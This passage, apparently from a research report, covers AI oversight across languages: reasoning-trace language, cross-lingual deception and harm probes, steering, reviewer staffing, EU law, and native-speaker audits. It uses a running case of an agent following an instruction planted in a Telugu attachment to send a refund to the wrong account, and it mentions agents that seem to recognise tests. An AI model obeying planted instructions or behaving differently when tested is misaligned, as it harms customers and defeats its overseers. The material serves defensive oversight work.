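An operator that wants readable traces can tell the agent which language to use. According to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), models often follow such instructions in their answers but not in their traces, particularly in low-resource languages. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that several small reasoning models also strayed more from the requested language as tasks got harder. An operator therefore has to check the language of the traces directly, including traces from difficult tasks.

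Requiring a model to reason in the user's language can greatly reduce its accuracy in maths. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, gave models questions in nine languages and had them reason either in English or in the language of the question. For a 32-billion-parameter model, reasoning in the question's language instead of English reduced accuracy on competition problems by 28.8% on average. The table shows how another model, Qwen3-8B, did on 500 easier problems. It scored 94.6% when both the question and the reasoning were in English.

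| Language of the question | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the same language |
|---|---|---|
| French | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| Thai | 91.6% | 77.4% |
| Marathi | 89.8% | 45.6% |
| Telugu | 90.2% | 30.0% |
| Swahili | 71.4% | 21.2% |

The first column shows that Qwen3-8B understood the Telugu questions well. Its difficulty was sustaining a long chain of reasoning in Telugu. Part of the gap arose because Barua and colleagues had trained this model on 20,000 reasoning traces, all in English. They found that training on traces translated into the other languages helped considerably.

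Making a model reason in the user's language can lower its performance much less on other tasks. *MET* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on moral questions and found that this lowered its score by 2.17 points on average. *DeepSEA* (2026) compared reasoning in English with reasoning in Southeast Asian languages and found that English was always at least as accurate, but that the most capable models depended on it less. If that trend continues, models will lose less accuracy when they reason in a language the user can read.

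Requiring English can also lower accuracy. In *Translating the Translator*, Agrawal, Feng and Leung (2026) split a reading task between two agents. The first read a passage and noted the relevant facts, and the second answered a question from those notes without seeing the passage. In one version, everything stayed in the language of the passage. In the other, the system translated the notes into English, the second agent answered in English, and the system translated the answer back. The same 8-billion-parameter model, Aya-23, did every step. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one, out of 300 questions per language.

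| Language | One agent | Two agents, original language | Two agents, through English | Cost of English (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 63.7% | 55.3% | 42.3% | 13.0 |
| Arabic | 54.7% | 43.0% | 26.3% | 16.7 |
| Chinese | 62.7% | 51.0% | 23.3% | 27.7 |
| Hindi | 57.0% | 44.3% | 13.7% | 30.6 |

Some of these losses come only from changes in wording. "Sierra Highway" counted as wrong because the expected answer was "Sierra Freeway". With partial credit for matching words, the loss in Chinese shrank from 27.7 to 18.1 points, but the loss in Hindi was still 27.9 points. Other errors were more serious. The translation turned the name of the American football player Kony Ealy into "Be Like Eli", and the second agent answered "Eli Manning", who is another player. A similar mistake in a payee's name could send money to the wrong person.

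Agrawal and colleagues suggest that their figures may be underestimates, because Aya-23 was built for multilingual use and weaker models would probably lose more. By the same reasoning, stronger models would lose less. Aya-23 is a small model from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a current leading model would lose.

Barua's results seem to favour English and Agrawal's the original language, but the two studies measured different things. Barua's models reasoned in English with the original question still in their context. Agrawal's second agent had only the translated notes and often had to reproduce a name or phrase exactly. The harm may therefore come less from reasoning in English than from losing the original text.

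Son and colleagues report results that fit this explanation. They trained two small models on reasoning traces written mainly in English, with names, quotations and key terms kept in Korean.

| Language of the traces | Gemma-3-4B, maths | Gemma-3-4B, Korean language and culture | Kanana-1.5-8B, maths | Kanana-1.5-8B, Korean language and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.1 | 50.3 | 60.5 | 66.2 |
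| Korean | 25.6 | 40.6 | 31.8 | 67.2 |
| Mixed | 55.8 | 54.9 | 57.4 | 74.6 |

The mixed traces gave the best score in three of the four comparisons. Son and colleagues tested accuracy, but the same format could help overseers. If the agent reasoned in English and quoted the customer's exact words where it relied on them, a reviewer who reads only English could follow its reasoning, and a Telugu reader could check a few quoted phrases without reading the whole conversation.

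The case for reasoning in English is strongest when an operator's reviewers all read English and its agent handles long calculations. One argument for using the user's language instead, made in *MET*, is that users can audit a model's reasoning only if they understand its language. Another is that what a model knows can vary by language. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, found that for 3 to 9% of maths questions, depending on the language, a small model was right when reasoning in another language but wrong when reasoning in English. They report that local languages also help with cultural questions, even in larger models. But on a test about food customs, letting the model choose its reasoning language added 4.35 points for their smallest Qwen model and only 0.73 for the largest.

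*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding models for reasoning in the user's language reduced their accuracy, especially in low-resource languages. Starting the trace with a suitable word, such as "Sawa" ("OK") for Swahili, made models keep to the language much more often with only a small loss of accuracy. An operator can also let the agent reason in whatever language works best and then translate the trace. This doesn't affect the agent's accuracy, but it brings back the risk of translation errors.

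### Training a probe in one language and testing it in another

To build a probe, researchers collect activations from examples that they have labelled, such as honest and deceptive answers. Each example gives a long list of numbers, $h$. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{deceptive}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

As before, $\sigma$ does the conversion. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that best separate the two groups. To test the probe in another language, researchers keep $w$ and $b$ fixed and apply them to activations from examples in that language. If the model represents deception similarly in both languages, a probe trained in English should still work.

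Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Probes require access to the model's activations, so the retailer could use one only if it ran the model itself or the model's developer offered probing as a service.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reported the best result across languages. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, answered questions about capital cities either honestly or under a role-play instruction to lie. A probe trained only on the English answers had an AUC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The prompts asking for lies were longer, so Nyoma added neutral filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched, and the AUC stayed at 1.000.

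This shows that some difference between the two groups carried over perfectly, but it may not have been deception. All the lies came from the same role-play format, while the honest prompts were plain questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise role-play. Nyoma tested for this separately by training probes on role-play lies and evaluating them on lies from a bluffing game, and the other way round. The average AUC was 0.873 within the same family of models and 0.821 across families. A signal of deception seemed to carry over imperfectly, but this test did not combine a change of format with a change of language. None of the four languages in the main result is low-resource.

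### Harmless requests that sound harmful

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) show how much a probe's score can depend on the choice of examples. They trained a probe on English prompts to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then tested it in nine other languages, including Telugu. In the easy test, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions unlike the harmful ones. In the hard test, they resembled harmful requests, as a question about killing a computer process might. The table gives AUCs for some of the languages in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

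| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The easy test would have suggested that the probe was ready for use in Telugu. In the hard test, its AUC for Telugu was 0.791. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the harmful Telugu prompts in that test would also flag about 38% of the harmless ones. In English, it would flag about 0.1%.

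A small translation model produced all the prompts, so bad translation could explain some of the drop. Balani and Panda checked this by comparing backtranslations of the prompts with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same, but from the easy test to the hard one, the AUC in Qwen2.5-7B fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. The number of tokens per word explains part of the pattern, though Hindi needed about as many as Amharic in Qwen2.5-7B and its AUC fell much less. With only nine languages and 450 prompts in each test, the cause remains uncertain. The AUC clearly drops in Telugu, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the 95% interval for the hard test runs from 0.666 to 0.899.

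Balani and Panda were responding to Aziz and colleagues (2026), who had tested similar probes in 23 languages. Those probes separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in low-resource languages as in English, even though the models' refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.9% to 43.9%. Aziz and colleagues concluded that the models still detected harm but applied the wrong threshold. They recovered many of the refusals by resetting the threshold with a few examples in each language. Balani and Panda reply that the harmless prompts in that study were too easy to tell from the harmful ones. Resetting the threshold can still be useful, but the recovered refusals don't show that the models distinguish harmful from harmless prompts well in those languages.

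The very weak refusal signals that Oppong and colleagues measured in four African languages don't necessarily contradict Aziz and colleagues' results. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a weak signal can still rank easy examples correctly even if most harmful ones fall below a threshold set on English data. When Oppong and colleagues also ran an English-trained probe on their prompts, it often gave harmful requests in Hausa and Twi a low probability of being unsafe.

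Setting a threshold is difficult even without a change of language. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a probe trained on one model kept most of its accuracy on later models developed from it. But a threshold chosen on one set of prompts did not suit another, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A Telugu operator would face this problem as well as the loss of accuracy in Telugu.

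### Probes that fail in their own language

A probe can do badly in a second language because it did not work in the language it was trained in. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, tested for this with probes that detect whether a verb agrees with its subject, a different task from detecting harm or deception. Rahbar trained a separate probe on XGLM-1.7B in each of 17 languages, then tested it in that language and in the other 16.

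In four of the 17 languages, the probe did no better than guessing (50%) on new sentences in the language it was trained on. Its accuracy was 49.7% in Arabic, 49.3% in Turkish, 43.3% in Urdu and 37.5% in Hindi, compared with an average of 72.9% across all 17. A lack of training examples does not seem to be the reason, since Basque reached 75.5% with only 163 training pairs, while the other 16 languages had 180 each.

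The failed probes complicate any claim that probes transfer poorly between unrelated languages. Across all language pairs, accuracy fell as grammatical distance grew, with a correlation of −0.66. Excluding the four languages where probes failed weakened the correlation to −0.47. But those four were also among the most distant from the rest, so Rahbar could not determine how much of the pattern came from distance and how much from probes that had never worked. A different layer of the model might have given working probes in all 17 languages. The result supports testing a probe within each language before interpreting its transfer, but it is weak evidence about whether safety probes would work in Hindi.

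### Changing what an agent does

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested whether an internal signal could change agents' tool calls. They gave three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters harmful requests, such as excluding job candidates from poor neighbourhoods, in five languages, including English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish. For each language, they compared activations from prompts that led to more harmful tool calls with activations from prompts that led to fewer. They used the difference as a direction for shifting the model's activations away from harmful calls while it worked.

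In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced harmful calls by an average of 44.4 percentage points when the direction came from the same language as the prompt, and by 20.0 points when it came from another. Hindi gained the least from other languages' directions, which reduced harmful calls by only 5.4 points, compared with 39.6 for its own. Transfer was strongest between Portuguese and Spanish. In Ministral-3-8B, the effect was small but carried over between languages. Qwen3.5-9B made too few harmful calls for the researchers to test a reduction.

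The direction made by combining all five languages also worked in Arabic, which was not one of them. Harmful calls in Llama fell by 22 points, though only 11 test scenarios had an Arabic version. In tests on larger models, random directions of the same strength changed the rate by less than 2 points, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction does not explain the effect. AI judges supplied all the labels, and no human checked them. In an audit of a larger Llama model, two other judges disagreed with each other on 59% of the cases they reviewed.

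All the probes described here would probably miss the payment to the repairer, because the customer's request is honest and the agent may not represent the payment as a lie or a harm. A more suitable probe would look for signs that an agent is following an instruction from a document instead of from the user. Its developer could train it on English examples, but would need Telugu conversations with and without such instructions to test whether it works for this customer.

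## Getting a case to someone who can read it and act

Suppose the rule that compares names on orders and bank accounts flags the payment to the repairer at 11 p.m. on a Friday, and the money clears at 3 a.m. Before then, the retailer has to recognise that the case is in Telugu, find someone who can read it, get a decision from someone with authority over payments, and freeze the money. It then has to tell the customer. With a better alarm, the retailer could start earlier but would still have to take all these steps.

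### Finding the right reader

To choose a reader, a review system needs the language of the case, which some companies don't record. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that Snapchat generally doesn't track the language of its content, so it gave EU regulators figures by country instead. Country would be a poor guide to language for the retailer. A Telugu speaker may live in Hyderabad, Dubai or Dallas, and people in Hyderabad also write in Urdu, Hindi and English.

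Automatic language identification could easily fail on the customer's short message in romanized Telugu and English. If the software labels it English, the case goes to a reviewer who can't read it and has to send it back. The attachment needs its own label, since it may be in a different language from the conversation. Even a correct label can be too broad. Meta, for example, may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect.

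The retailer also needs a list of who reads which language and how well. Under EU rules, a platform can count a moderator for a language only if they have reached at least level B2, the fourth of six on the European scale, according to Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study of platforms' reports. Someone at that level can follow an ordinary complaint but may miss sarcasm, slang or a regional expression. Companies also assign moderators to related languages. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok's eight Croatian moderators also handled Serbian posts. Speakers of the two languages understand each other easily, but a Croatian moderator may know less about Serbian insults and politics.

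### The cost of night cover

A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40, so keeping one seat filled around the clock takes

$$\frac{168}{40} = 4.2 \ \text{people}$$

If holidays, illness and training take up 15% of the readers' time, the number needed rises to 4.2 / 0.85 = 4.9. Suppose the retailer gets six Telugu cases a day and each takes 15 minutes. It would be paying five salaries for an hour and a half of work a day. Most companies would settle for a reader who works part of the week, and cases that arrive at other times would wait.

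The table shows how long cases wait for a reader if they are equally likely to arrive at any hour, a reader on duty starts on them at once, and nobody takes leave.

| Full-time readers | Hours covered | Average wait | Cases that wait more than four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weekdays, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 15.2 hours | 64% |
| 2 | Weekdays, 8 a.m. to midnight | 10.1 hours | 40% |
| 3 | Weekdays, around the clock | 6.9 hours | 26% |
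| 4.2 | The whole week | 0 | 0% |

With one reader, nearly two-thirds of payments like the one to the repairer would clear before anyone who could read Telugu opened the case. Real waits may be shorter, because customers mostly write when they are awake and the retailer can hire a reader in their time zone. But someone planning a fraud could make the wait longer by writing on a Friday night.

An agent can send a payment seconds after it reads a file. Unless the retailer delays payments, a human reader can't stop the payment, only reverse it before the money clears. Human review is often slower than that. In Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), the median time between a notice of illegal content and the company's first action was 9.2 hours, and people reviewed all of these notices. The figure covers all languages together, so the wait in a small language could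 be much longer. Euronews, whose operation is closer to the retailer's in size, covers 13 languages with the equivalent of one full-time moderator, or about three hours per language per week, according to its *Annual moderation report*. The only appeal it received took 34 days, which may not be typical.

Sharing readers would reduce the cost. If ten companies with the same number of Telugu cases used one pool of five readers, the pool would have 15 hours of work a day, and each company would pay half a salary. The readers would need to learn ten sets of rules and have access to ten companies' customer data. They would also need clear authority, since outsourcing can obscure who is responsible for a decision, according to the Danish study.

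### Briefing a manager who cannot read the evidence

Gaube and colleagues expect an overseer to have both understanding and control. In the refund case, these may be split between a junior employee who reads Telugu and a finance manager who doesn't but has the power to stop the payment. The manager then knows the Telugu text only through the junior employee's summary.

A similar split can arise on large platforms. X, formerly Twitter, says its reviewers can ask for a second or third opinion, then pass a difficult case to specialists and finally to the company's lawyers. The specialists have in-depth training, expertise in the language of the case, or both, so a case can move up to someone with more authority who can't read it.

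The junior employee might write, "Customer wants a refund for a broken mixer. Repairer's report asks for payment to the repairer's account. They may have agreed this." Each sentence is defensible, but the manager can't tell that the last one is a guess that nothing in the customer's message supports. The summary also leaves out the best evidence of fraud, which is that the request in the report is addressed to AI systems. The manager can't work that out from the summary, however good their judgement. A junior employee who had never seen a planted instruction might have left it out because they thought it was a technical oddity.

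The junior can help by copying the decisive sentence in Telugu, adding a literal translation, separating guesses from facts, and noting what the customer did not write. A second Telugu reader could check one sentence in a minute but would need much longer to check the summary against the whole conversation.

The retailer could save time by having a language model write the summary, but the manager might accept its mistakes. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. The radiologists could at least examine the images themselves, while a manager who doesn't read Telugu has much less to check a summary against.

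A simpler solution is to let the junior employee freeze a payment for a day without asking anyone. The manager can decide later, when there is time for questions, whether to release it. The retailer would also have to make clear that it won't punish an honest mistake. The EDPS notes that people sometimes avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right.

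### Stopping the payment and telling the customer

If no Telugu reader is on duty, the reviewer has to decide without understanding the case. Let $p$ be the chance that the payment is wrong, $L$ the loss if it goes through, and $D$ the cost of delaying an honest refund. Freezing the payment is better on average when

$$pL > (1-p)D, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{D}{L + D}$$

With 4,000 rupees at stake and an invented delay cost of 200 rupees, the threshold is 200 / 4,200, or about 5%. If more than one in twenty payments with mismatched names are wrong, the reviewer should freeze all such payments until someone who reads Telugu can check them. Honest Telugu-speaking customers would then wait longer than English-speaking ones, so the retailer should track how often it delays refunds in each language.

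Freezing the payment doesn't change the agent. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns and redesign or retrain the system. The case therefore also has to reach the developers, who probably don't read Telugu either. They need the planted instruction in the original Telugu, because an agent that ignores the English translation might still obey the original.

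The agent could also ask for help before it acts, but the EDPS warns against assuming that it will. A system may detect high uncertainty and still carry on if its designers gave it no explicit way to hand over a decision. The retailer could make the agent stop and call in a person whenever the payee's name differs from the customer's.

The customer still believes the money is on its way, because the agent said so in Telugu. The customer might not read a correction in English, and might then ask for the refund again and start a second payment. The retailer can have a Telugu speaker write a few standard messages in advance, in both scripts, for payments it has delayed, cancelled or sent to the wrong account.

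### Users at risk of self-harm

Delay is much more dangerous when a user tells a chatbot they want to die. The chatbot can give the user a helpline number, and its operator may also pass the conversation to a person, but a language barrier can interfere with both.

A helpline has to suit the user's country as well as their language. If a chatbot recognises Telugu and gives an Indian number, that may not help someone in Germany, but a German number may lead to someone who speaks only German. Helplines also have the same staffing problem as the retailer, so a line that lists a language may have nobody who speaks it at night. An operator can ask each helpline which languages it covers at which hours, and keep the answers up to date.

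The system also has to recognise the danger, and it can fail to do so even in English. The EDPS cites Babylon Health's symptom checker, which a British health service used. In 2018 England's care regulator described cases in which the checker had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks, and a BBC investigation in 2020 found that it still missed critical symptoms. Whether an emergency is physical or psychological, a chatbot that doesn't recognise it won't hand the user over to a person. Meta sensibly moves posts about suicide towards the front of its review queue, but this helps only if someone who reads the post's language is working.

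### What companies disclose about their reviewers

Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act makes it possible to compare platforms' staffing with the table above. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report their moderation staff "broken down by each applicable official language of the Member States" (quoted in DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures*, 2023). They must also report the accuracy of their automated moderation in each language. The reports appear at least every six months. The first ones in a standard format came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

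The Danish study found from those reports that none of the eight social media platforms it examined had moderators for all 24 official EU languages. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube each covered 23, TikTok 22, Snapchat 13, LinkedIn 12, X 9 and Pinterest 8. The next table combines the study's counts with figures from Meta's earlier report. Facebook and Instagram share the reviewers counted in the table. The last column gives the share of Facebook's automated actions against users' posts that Meta later reversed.

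| Language | Reviewers, January–June 2025 | Reviewers, July–December 2025 | Automated actions reversed, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 0 | 0 | 6.3% |
| Maltese | 1 | 1 | 24.7% |
| Latvian | 3 | 2 | 10.2% |
| Estonian | 3 | 3 | 6.4% |
| Danish | 23 | 25 | 16.2% |
| Portuguese | 2,154 | 1,923 | 16.5% |
| Spanish | 3,045 | 2,961 | 20.6% |

Meta had too few reviewers for Maltese, Latvian or Estonian to keep one on duty around the clock in any of those languages, even if they all worked full time. Its one Maltese reviewer could cover at most 40 of the week's 168 hours. Meta also had about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for material that can be judged without knowing the language, such as nudity. But a threat written in Maltese on a Saturday would probably have to wait or go to a machine.

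The counts are only a rough guide to capacity. The Danish study notes that few platforms report the hours their moderators work, and that some count a multilingual moderator once for each language. After the Danish centre published an earlier study, Meta raised its Danish count for 2023 from 6 to 25. Meta also uses its Spanish and Portuguese reviewers for posts from outside the EU.

The accuracy figures are even harder to interpret. Meta reversed only 6.3% of its automated actions in Irish, one of the lowest rates. That could mean the software made few mistakes, or that few people appealed and no Irish reader was there to notice the errors. Meta cautions that it doesn't reverse every error and that not every reversal corrects an error.

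Trujillo and colleagues also collected the platforms' overall scores for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000 but a recall of 0.52, which is possible because most posts are harmless. If one post in 10,000 breaks the rules, and the software misses half of those but makes no other errors, it still classifies 99.995% of posts correctly. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for users' content and 0.9996 for advertisements, a difference so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing. Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 languages. X gave them for seven languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke them down by country instead, and Pinterest didn't break them down by language or country.

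In newer reports covering the first half of 2026, Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900, according to Social Media Today, while TikTok added 64 moderators. These totals don't show which languages gained or lost moderators.

The reporting duty doesn't cover Telugu, Arabic, Turkish or Russian because they are not official EU languages, although many people in the EU use them. Meta's 2025 report mentions additional reviewers for such languages but gives no number for them. The Media Leader reports that most platforms gave counts only for EU languages. Platforms also don't have to disclose the language of the posts they moderate, as *Trading nuance for scale?* points out, so outsiders can't work out from these reports how many cases each reader handles. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared staffing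 with the amount users post in each language. It found that millions of people in the EU who use smaller platforms, including X, post in languages with no human moderators.

Much less is public about who reviews AI chatbot conversations for abuse, who responds to users in crisis, and which languages those people read. The Commission's list of services that publish Article 42 reports includes social networks, shops and search engines, but no stand-alone chatbot, so the reports don't contain these figures for chatbots. Developers could publish them voluntarily, and the retailer could ask for them before it buys an agent.

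### Whether the AI Act requires language skills

The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act cover only high-risk uses, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They could apply to a bank's credit system that reads applicants' documents in Turkish, but probably not to the refund agent.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly to give companies standards and guidelines before they had to comply.

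Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems. They must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, notice anomalies, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article explicitly requires overseers to know particular languages.

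There is still a good case that some duties imply language skills. An overseer can hardly interpret output correctly or notice something odd in it without understanding what it says. "Necessary competence" also depends on the task, which includes Turkish if the system reads Turkish documents. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal analysis of the original Act, argues from purpose that overseers need enough awareness of what a system is doing for their oversight to be real. It adds that software may support this awareness but can't replace it. A bank employee who approves translated summaries with no way to check them might not meet that standard.

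A bank could argue from the AI Act's wording that good translation software and a Turkish-speaking colleague on call are enough. EU lawmakers explicitly asked for moderators' "linguistic expertise" in the Digital Services Act, so they could have mentioned language in the AI Act's oversight rules, but they did not. A recital, part of the AI Act's introductory text, explains competence as an adequate level of AI literacy, which suggests knowledge of AI more than of Turkish. Article 14 also requires measures in proportion to the risk, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

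These arguments fit together if the duty applies to the arrangement as a whole. An individual overseer may not need to read Turkish, but someone with access to the evidence must be able to understand it before the decision takes effect. The higher the risk, the stronger the proof must be that this works. This reading would allow machine translation for routine cases but would not let a bank reject a loan based on a Turkish document that nobody involved could check.

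In Principle also identifies a more basic weakness in Article 26, which, read literally, specifies who should carry out oversight but doesn't require deployers to have any. The paper rejects that reading, partly because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. Providers can therefore settle the language question themselves. If the instructions for a credit system require someone who reads the applicant's language to check every rejection, a bank that uses the system has to find such a person.

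## Testing oversight language by language, and acting on the result

Whatever the law requires, the retailer needs to know whether its oversight works in Telugu. Its English-only reviewers can't tell from their own work, because they never see the conversations the filter misses and can't notice when a smooth translation leaves out a line. Automatic scores can mislead too. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary of the institutes' chat exercise, reports that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages until people who knew the languages checked them.

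The retailer can do the same with a native-speaker audit, in which people fluent in a language read a sample of cases and measure how well the rest of the system handles them.

### Running a native-speaker audit

The sample has to include conversations that nobody flagged, because flagged ones can't show what the filter missed. The retailer should select conversations by the language of the customer's messages and attachments, not of the agent's replies, because the agent may reply in a different language. In the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues found that one model's output matched the language of the task in only about half of the Telugu runs. Telugu script, romanized Telugu and mixed text each need their own share of the sample, since a filter may handle one well and another badly.

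Suppose the retailer has 10,000 Telugu conversations in a month and the filter flags 500 of them (these numbers are invented). Auditors read 200 of the flagged conversations and find 70 harmful ones. They also read 400 of the other 9,500 and find 4. Scaling up these rates gives an estimated 175 harmful conversations among the flagged ones and 95 among the rest, so the filter's recall is about 175 / 270, or 65%. But the estimate of 95 is based on only four harmful conversations. The true number could plausibly be from about 26 to 241, so recall could be between 42% and 87%.

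To get more out of its samples, Pinterest selects more heavily from posts that are likely to be harmful. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample in which posts with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to be selected. Each post counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so one that is ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much. Every post has some chance of selection, so poor risk scores tend to make the estimate less precise without biasing it. This is useful in a language where the operator has reason to distrust its filter. Pinterest has a language model label the sample, but only after comparing the model's labels with the majority verdicts of three people. The retailer would need to make that comparison in Telugu.

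Auditors should label each case without knowing whether the filter flagged it or what an AI judge concluded. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* recommends this kind of blind testing. The institutes' agent exercise was only partly blind, because annotators could still look up the judges' verdicts.

Two people should label every case separately. Annotators in the chat exercise sometimes changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again, so one person's label is unreliable. Annotators also need more options than "harmful" and "harmless". The institutes recommend extra labels for gibberish, off-topic answers and mixed languages, and the auditors need written rules for when to answer "can't tell". In the agent exercise, some annotators chose that kind of label readily while others forced a verdict.

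An auditor who knows Telugu also needs to have seen planted instructions. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that tests for weapons and cyberattack risks need people who know both the language and the subject. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends in its checklist that researchers record annotators' language skills, expertise, pay and conflicts of interest, and that they provide human evaluation and confidence estimates in every language where they use an AI judge.

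When the two auditors disagree, they can discuss the case or let a third person decide, but the retailer should first record how often they disagreed. If two careful Telugu readers differ on 15% of cases, a judge that differs from them on 15% may be about as good as the audit can detect. Some disagreements will remain because the retailer's rules are unclear, and those rules need rewriting.

An audit can also show that a judge is good enough to use. Caciolai and colleagues compared their AI judge with human labels in all eleven languages of the phone-task test. On the cases the judge decided, kappa ranged from 0.886 in Turkish to 0.971 in English and Mandarin. The judge only checked messages and answers, and Telugu was not among the languages, but any operator could make the same comparison for its own judge.

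### How many cases are enough

Suppose that auditors know that $n$ cases are harmful, and the system catches all of them. The true miss rate, $m$, may still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is $(1-m)^n$. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time is given by

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

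Drug safety researchers use this "rule of three" when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. Here, the table shows how many randomly sampled conversations auditors would have to read to find the harmful ones if 1% of conversations are harmful.

| Known harmful cases, none missed | Miss rate, with 95% confidence | Conversations to read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | under 10% | 3,000 |
| 100 | under 3% | 10,000 |
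| 300 | under 1% | 30,000 |

Reading 30,000 conversations at two minutes each takes 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. Having two people label each conversation doubles that. An operator with 50 languages would need 15,000 known harmful cases, and finding them by random sampling would require reading 1.5 million conversations.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages and sexes. If only 30 of the retailer's 300 cases are in romanized Telugu, a perfect score on those 30 supports only the claim that the error rate for romanized messages is under 10%.

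Most filters will miss some harmful cases, and the operator then needs an ordinary confidence interval for recall. If a filter catches 18 of 30 harmful cases, its recall is between about 42% and 78%. If it catches 180 of 300, the range narrows to about 54% to 66%. Showing that a Telugu filter is good therefore takes hundreds of cases, although a few dozen can be enough to show that it is bad.

### Planting test cases

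The retailer can avoid most of this reading by planting test cases whose answers it already knows. A Telugu speaker writes a harmful conversation, perhaps with a repairer's report like the one in the refund case. The retailer then runs it through the live system from a test customer's account, with payments that move no real money. Reviewers know that some cases are tests, but not which ones.

Planted cases can test every step of oversight. If the filter flags 180 of 300 planted cases and reviewers understand 126 of those 180, the success rates are 60% and 70%, each measured on the cases that reached that step. These are the rates to use in the chain formula. Some cases should arrive at 11 p.m. on a Friday, because a test during office hours doesn't measure night cover.

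Testing the parts of an oversight system separately can miss a broken connection between them. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), Zhang, Wang and Lei studied an agent that took orders in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. In a batch of 100 conversations, the automatic gate meant to stop failures flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. By the rule of three, the gate's recall was below about 13%. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge noted a suspected fault in 125, but the gate did not use those notes. It reacted only when the agent failed to respond or broke a fixed rule. Testing the judge's comprehension in either language would not have revealed this missing connection.

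Test sets need harmless cases as well as harmful ones. An early version of *HaloGuard 1.0* treated Chinese script as a sign of danger, so it would have looked nearly perfect in Chinese if tested only on harmful cases.

Native speakers should write the test cases rather than translate them from English. The Frontier Model Forum warns that translated tests can change in meaning and leave out harms that have no English equivalent. Translation errors can also create differences in results between languages that have nothing to do with the system. Even the large study of refusals by Zhang, Patel and colleagues had native speakers evaluate answers only in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and relied on Google Translate for the other non-English languages.

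A perfect score on planted cases is still weaker evidence than it looks. The rule of three assumes independent cases, and 300 versions of one trick are closer to one case than to 300. Testers also can't plant frauds they haven't thought of. An agent may recognise a test, too. Seah and colleagues found at least seven English runs in which an agent seemed aware that its environment was simulated. The retailer should keep its cases private and replace them regularly, to keep them out of models' training data. It should also keep reading some real conversations, partly to learn what to plant next.

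### Correcting a flag count

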